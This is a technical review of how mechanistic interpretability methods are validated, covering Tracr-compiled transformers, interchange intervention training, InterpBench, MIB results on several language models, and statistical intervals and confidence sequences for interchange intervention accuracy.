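*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that translates a short program into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language with two kinds of operation. One changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP does, and the other averages values from selected positions, as an attention head does.

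Their main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the text "xacx", the program marks each token as 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiler works in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with one node per operation.
2. Work out which values each node can take.
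3. Translate each node into a ready-made MLP or attention head.
4. Assign these parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own directions in the residual stream, which no other variable uses.
6. Combine the parts in each layer and write out the weight matrices.

For this program, the residual stream has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the answer. The researcher therefore knows both the algorithm and the alignment.

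Another compiled program sorts a list by counting how many items are smaller than each item and moving the item to the position with that number, starting from 0. For 3, 1, 4, 2 the counts are 2, 0, 3, 1, and for 9, 7, 8, 5 they are 3, 1, 2, 0. If we swap the second set of counts into the first run, the network should return the unsorted list 2, 1, 4, 3. The same kind of swap in mergesort left the output sorted, so a test that accepts mergesort as this network's algorithm is faulty.

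Compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero and that no two variables share a direction. Lindner and colleagues used a learned matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, but this leaves the empty components in place. A method that works on a compiled network may therefore fail on a trained one.

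### Training a network to follow an algorithm

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, start with an ordinary network and train it until swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts. Their method, interchange intervention training, minimizes

Σ_{b,s} Loss( algorithm's output on b after the swap, network's output on b after the swap )

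Here the researcher fixes the alignment in advance, and gradient descent adjusts the weights. DAS minimizes the same kind of sum, but it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts a rotation. For an algorithm with one intermediate variable, a loss of zero on all pairs guarantees that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

Their worked example is an AND network like the one in the DAS example, with inputs of 1 or 0:

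h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1 is above 0, and it is right on all four inputs. The algorithm is also the same, and the alignment pairs its variables V₁ and V₂ with h₁ and h₂. Each variable has 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 swaps. Six fail, so the IIA is 81.25%.

In one failure, the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0), and the intervention swaps V₁. Both variables are then true, so the algorithm outputs "true". The network has h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = 0.5, which gives a logit of −0.05, or a 48.8% probability of "true", so it outputs "false".

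The training step changes each weight in proportion to its influence on this error. With a step size of 0.1, the constant goes from −1 to −0.9488, the weight 0.45 becomes 0.5012, and 0.5 becomes 0.5512. The output weights on h₁ and h₂, which were both 1, become 1.0231 and 1.0256. The two weights of 0.05 don't change, because they multiply zeros on these inputs. The same swap now gives

1.0231 × 0.5012 + 1.0256 × 0.5512 − 0.9488 = 0.13

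and the network answers "true". After this single step, all 32 swaps succeed, although the loss is still well above zero.

No input to the original network produces h₁ = 0.45 together with h₂ = 0.5, so only a swap can create that state. Interchange intervention training therefore trains a network on states that never occur in normal training.

### Parts outside the intended circuit

Interchange intervention training swaps only the aligned parts of a network, so it does not directly constrain the others. Suppose the algorithm computes 3x + 2, and one node of the network holds this value. Two other nodes hold x and −x, and the output is the sum of all three. Swapping the aligned node always gives the output the algorithm predicts, because the other two cancel. But if we run the network on x = 1 and replace only the node holding x with its value from x = 4, the output changes from 5 to 5 + 4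 − 1 = 8.

Gupta and colleagues prevent this with a second loss, which they call the strictness loss:

Σ_{b,s} Loss( correct output on b, network's output on b after swapping an unaligned part )

With squared error, the swap above would add (8 − 5)² = 9 to the loss. An unaligned part can still contribute to the output without increasing this loss if it always adds the same constant. A third loss trains the network to answer correctly when nothing is swapped.

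The InterpBench benchmark has 86 small transformers, of which 85 follow programs compiled with Tracr and one follows a simplified version of the circuit for the sentence about Mary and John. The 16 main models were trained until every swap on held-out inputs had the predicted effect and no swap of an unaligned part changed the output. In networks trained without the strictness loss, several parts outside the circuit strongly affected the output.

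In the strictly trained networks, only parts inside the intended circuits mattered under resampling and mean ablation. Under zero ablation, some outside parts also had an effect. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, or that zero ablation may be unreliable, as many researchers already think.

The evaluation compared five methods that search for circuits by how well each ranked the true circuit's connections above the rest. It did not include causal scrubbing. ACDC, which uses interventions to decide which connections matter, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over the network's parts. An earlier comparison, on circuits worked out by hand, had found the two about equally good. Edge attribution patching, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients, did poorly in its basic form, but a refined form did about as well as ACDC.

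These networks are less suitable for judging interchange interventions. The evidence that they run the algorithm is that they pass interchange interventions, so they have a high IIA by construction. Compiled networks don't have this problem, because the algorithm is written into their weights.

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared measures of validity directly in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They collected ten simulated systems with generally accepted explanations, then altered either the system or the explanation so that the two no longer matched. They tested which of more than thirty measures could tell the valid explanations from the broken ones. Measures based on matching outputs, on sensitivity to inputs or on the information in internal states could not do this reliably. Causal measures could, but only if they included interventions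 on variables that the explanation leaves out, as the strictness loss does.

Méloux and colleagues propose such a measure, the causal abstraction error, which is how far the explanation's values are from the system's after matching interventions. It passed every check, and its value could stabilize with as few as 30 sampled interventions. They tested their own measure on their own benchmark with alignments they wrote by hand, so the result is only weak evidence of how it performs when researchers search for an alignment.

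### Scoring methods on language models

On large language models, a benchmark can score methods only against a hypothesized algorithm. *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) does this for methods that locate causal variables. It uses Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small. Its tasks are the sentences about two people, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, school science questions, two-digit addition, and facts about cities.

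For multiple choice, the hypothesized algorithm finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose the right answer is fourth among A, B, C and D in the base, and second among W, X, Y and Z in the source. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer "B", and swapping in the source's letter should make it answer "X", so the different answers distinguish the two variables. Mueller and colleagues discard examples that the model gets wrong without any swap.

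The table shows the IIA in percent for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn, without any hypothesis, to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. The last two rows come from a competition on the same benchmark, reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

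| Method | Position of the answer | Carry in addition | Continent of a city | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) |
| Learned choice of neurons | 66 (73) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) |
| Learned choice of sparse autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) |
| Whole activation | 46 (68) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) |
| DAS with a simple nonlinear step | not entered | 53 (65) | 84 (89) | 70 (79) |
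| DAS with a small neural network during training | 81 (94) | not entered | 83 (89) | 70 (78) |

Among the original methods, DAS usually came first. Mueller and colleagues don't find this surprising, because only DAS builds its directions from the algorithm's predictions. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. Swapping the whole activation fails on the city task because a swap has to change one fact, such as the continent, without changing the others.

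The carry is the hardest variable. If the base is 17 + 25, which carries a one, and the source is 30 + 47, which doesn't, swapping the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32. The best layer reached 65% on Llama-3.1, and the results on Gemma-2 were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable or may store it nonlinearly. On a compiled network, the researcher would know that the variable exists and could attribute a failure to the method.

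The two later entries, both from one team, raised the average scores on the city facts by 8 to 12 points but made no progress on the carry. As of November 2025, these were the latest competition results, and the leaderboard was still open. Arad and colleagues ask for more controls, because a nonlinear map that computes the variable itself can score as well on an IIA leaderboard as one that finds the variable in the model.

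### From built networks to trained ones

The second part of MIB scores methods for finding circuits. It includes one network trained to run a known circuit for the sentences about two people, so the same methods can be compared on built and ordinary networks. Patching each connection exactly scored 0.28 at picking out the true connections of the built network, worse than the 0.44 of a random ranking. On GPT-2 Small, the same method found the circuits that behaved most like the full model, at a distance of 0.02 compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Another method, information flow routes, scored 0.71 on the built network but did worse than random on Llama-3.1. A refined form of attribution patching was among the best on both kinds of network.

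The two scores measure different things, since only the built network has known connections to recover. Exact patching was also slow, so Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. Still, the ranking of methods on built networks is a poor predictor of their ranking on other networks.

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that fails on these small networks will not give faithful results on large ones. This seems reasonable but may be too strong, because some failures may come from how they built the networks. They found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained them to perfect scores, and that this could explain why gradient-based methods did badly.

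Success on InterpBench also carries over poorly to language models. Each InterpBench model performs one task, whereas a language model performs thousands with the same components. The intended variables occupy whole heads and MLPs, so the benchmark can't test methods such as DAS, which search for directions in activation space.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, found a similar gap between built and trained networks. They wrote statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary, and applied them to six published circuits. The circuits hard-coded into a model met all three criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. The tests don't check what a circuit's parts compute,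 so a circuit could pass all of them even if the researcher is wrong about its algorithm.

### How precise an IIA is

Even with the right hypothesis and a fair test, an IIA is an estimate from a sample of swaps. If 170 of 200 random swaps succeed, the IIA is 85%, with a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) = 0.025. The usual 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side, from 80% to 90%.

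This formula is an approximation and breaks down near 100%. If all 200 swaps succeed, it gives an interval of zero width, although a network that fails on 1.5% of swaps would still pass all 200 about one time in twenty. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that is valid for any sample size and any score between 0 and 1. Its half-width is

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of swaps and δ is the permitted probability of error. For 200 swaps and δ = 0.05 this is 0.096, so the interval runs from 75% to 95%. A half-width of 5 points takes 738 swaps, and 1 point takes 18,445.

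It is easier to tell which of two algorithms is better if both are tested on the same swaps. Suppose one succeeds on 170 of 200 swaps and a rival on 160. If each was tested on a separate sample, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2 to 12 points, so the rival might be just as good. If both were tested on the same sample and their results differ on only 18 swaps, with the first succeeding on 14 of these and the rival on 4, the interval is 1 to 9 points, which favours the first algorithm.

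All these formulas assume independent swaps. The 2021 study of natural language inference ran a million swaps, one for each ordered pair of 1,000 examples, so each example took part in almost 2,000 of them. An interval computed with n = 1,000,000 would be far too narrow.

### Choosing and stopping after seeing the results

An interval for one location is misleading if the researcher picked that location because it scored well. In the hierarchical equality task, a location with no influence on the output scores about 56% on average. If a researcher tests 100 such locations with 200 fresh swaps each, the best will typically score about 64%. Its uncorrected interval runs from 57% to 71%, which seems to rule out the 56% expected by chance. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of locations. This widens the interval to between 52% and 76%, which includes 56% again.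 MIB's best-layer scores involve this kind of selection, and its multiple-choice test sets have only 50 questions each.

Stopping early causes a similar problem. Suppose the true IIA is 85%, and a researcher computes an ordinary 95% interval after every 100 swaps, up to 1,000. The probability that at least one of the ten intervals excludes 85% is about 19%, not 5%. A researcher who stops at the first interval that supports the desired claim will be wrong too often.

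Researchers also look for failures on purpose, which biases the average in the other direction. Suppose 10% of swaps involve an unusual kind of input on which the algorithm succeeds half the time, and it succeeds on 95% of the rest. The IIA is 90.5%. If the researcher notices the failures and draws 55% of the swaps from the unusual kind, the plain average falls to about 70%, which is correct for the researcher's sample but not for the population the claim is about.

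### Intervals that allow for monitoring

Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, addresses these problems for any score between 0 and 1. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers. The method then replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with probability 1 − δ, so the researcher can check the results after every swap and stop at any time.

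A simple way to construct the sequence is to divide the permitted error δ among all possible stopping points. Swap number n gets δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²), and these shares add up to δ. After 200 swaps, the resulting interval has a half-width of 19 points, twice that of the interval for a sample size fixed in advance.

A tighter construction uses betting. For each candidate value m of the IIA, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on the outcome of each swap at odds that would be fair if m were the true value. If the odds are fair, the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so we can reject m if it does. For example, to rule out an IIA of 90%, a gambler who uses a bet size of 0.5 on success multiplies the capital by 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.9) = 1.05 with every success. The capital exceeds 20 after 62 successes in a row.

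When researchers look for failures, the method weights each swap by its probability under the stated distribution divided by its probability under the distribution they sampled from. In the example above, the unusual swaps get a weight of 0.10/0.55 = 0.18 and the others 0.90/0.45 = 2. The weighted average is again 90.5%. Researchers must draw a fixed share of swaps from the stated distribution to keep the weights from growing too large.

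Asiaee tested the method by comparing a small network that recognizes handwritten digits with reduced versions that keep 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each interchange intervention swapped a random selection of the remaining units. The table gives the resulting IIA.

| How the reduced network was made | Each unit swapped with probability 0.5 | Each unit swapped with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
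| Keep the units whose activations vary most | 69% | 99% |
| Merge units with learned linear formulas | 56% | 98% |
| Keep random units | 52% | 95% |

With the milder swaps, the method certified an IIA of at least 90% for all three, including the random selection. Certifying the first took 64 swaps with betting and 1,141 with the simple construction. With the harsher swaps, the method certified none of them. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the swaps were drawn, and a threshold that random units can pass is too easy.

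Asiaee also applied the method to GPT-2 Small and the sentences about two people, changing the prompt and then restoring the activations of chosen attention heads. Restoring three heads recovered 96.4% of the original preference for the right name, and restoring thirteen recovered 97.2%. Certifying a recovery of at least 95% took 840 swaps for the three heads and 357 for the thirteen. These results support a claim about which heads make up the circuit, but not about the algorithm those heads implement.

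Actively looking for failures did not reduce the number of swaps needed. To show that one of the digit networks had an IIA below 70%, random sampling needed a median of 88 swaps over five runs, and a sampler that learned from earlier failures needed 118. To certify an IIA of at least 90% for another digit network, random sampling needed 1,217 swaps and the learning sampler needed 3,800. The weights that correct the learning sampler's average also make that average noisier.

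Asiaee stresses that the method estimates a score but does not establish that the score captures the network's mechanism. In the toy network with a dormant unit, every swap along the illusory direction succeeds, so the method would certify an IIA of at least 90% for that direction after a few dozen swaps.
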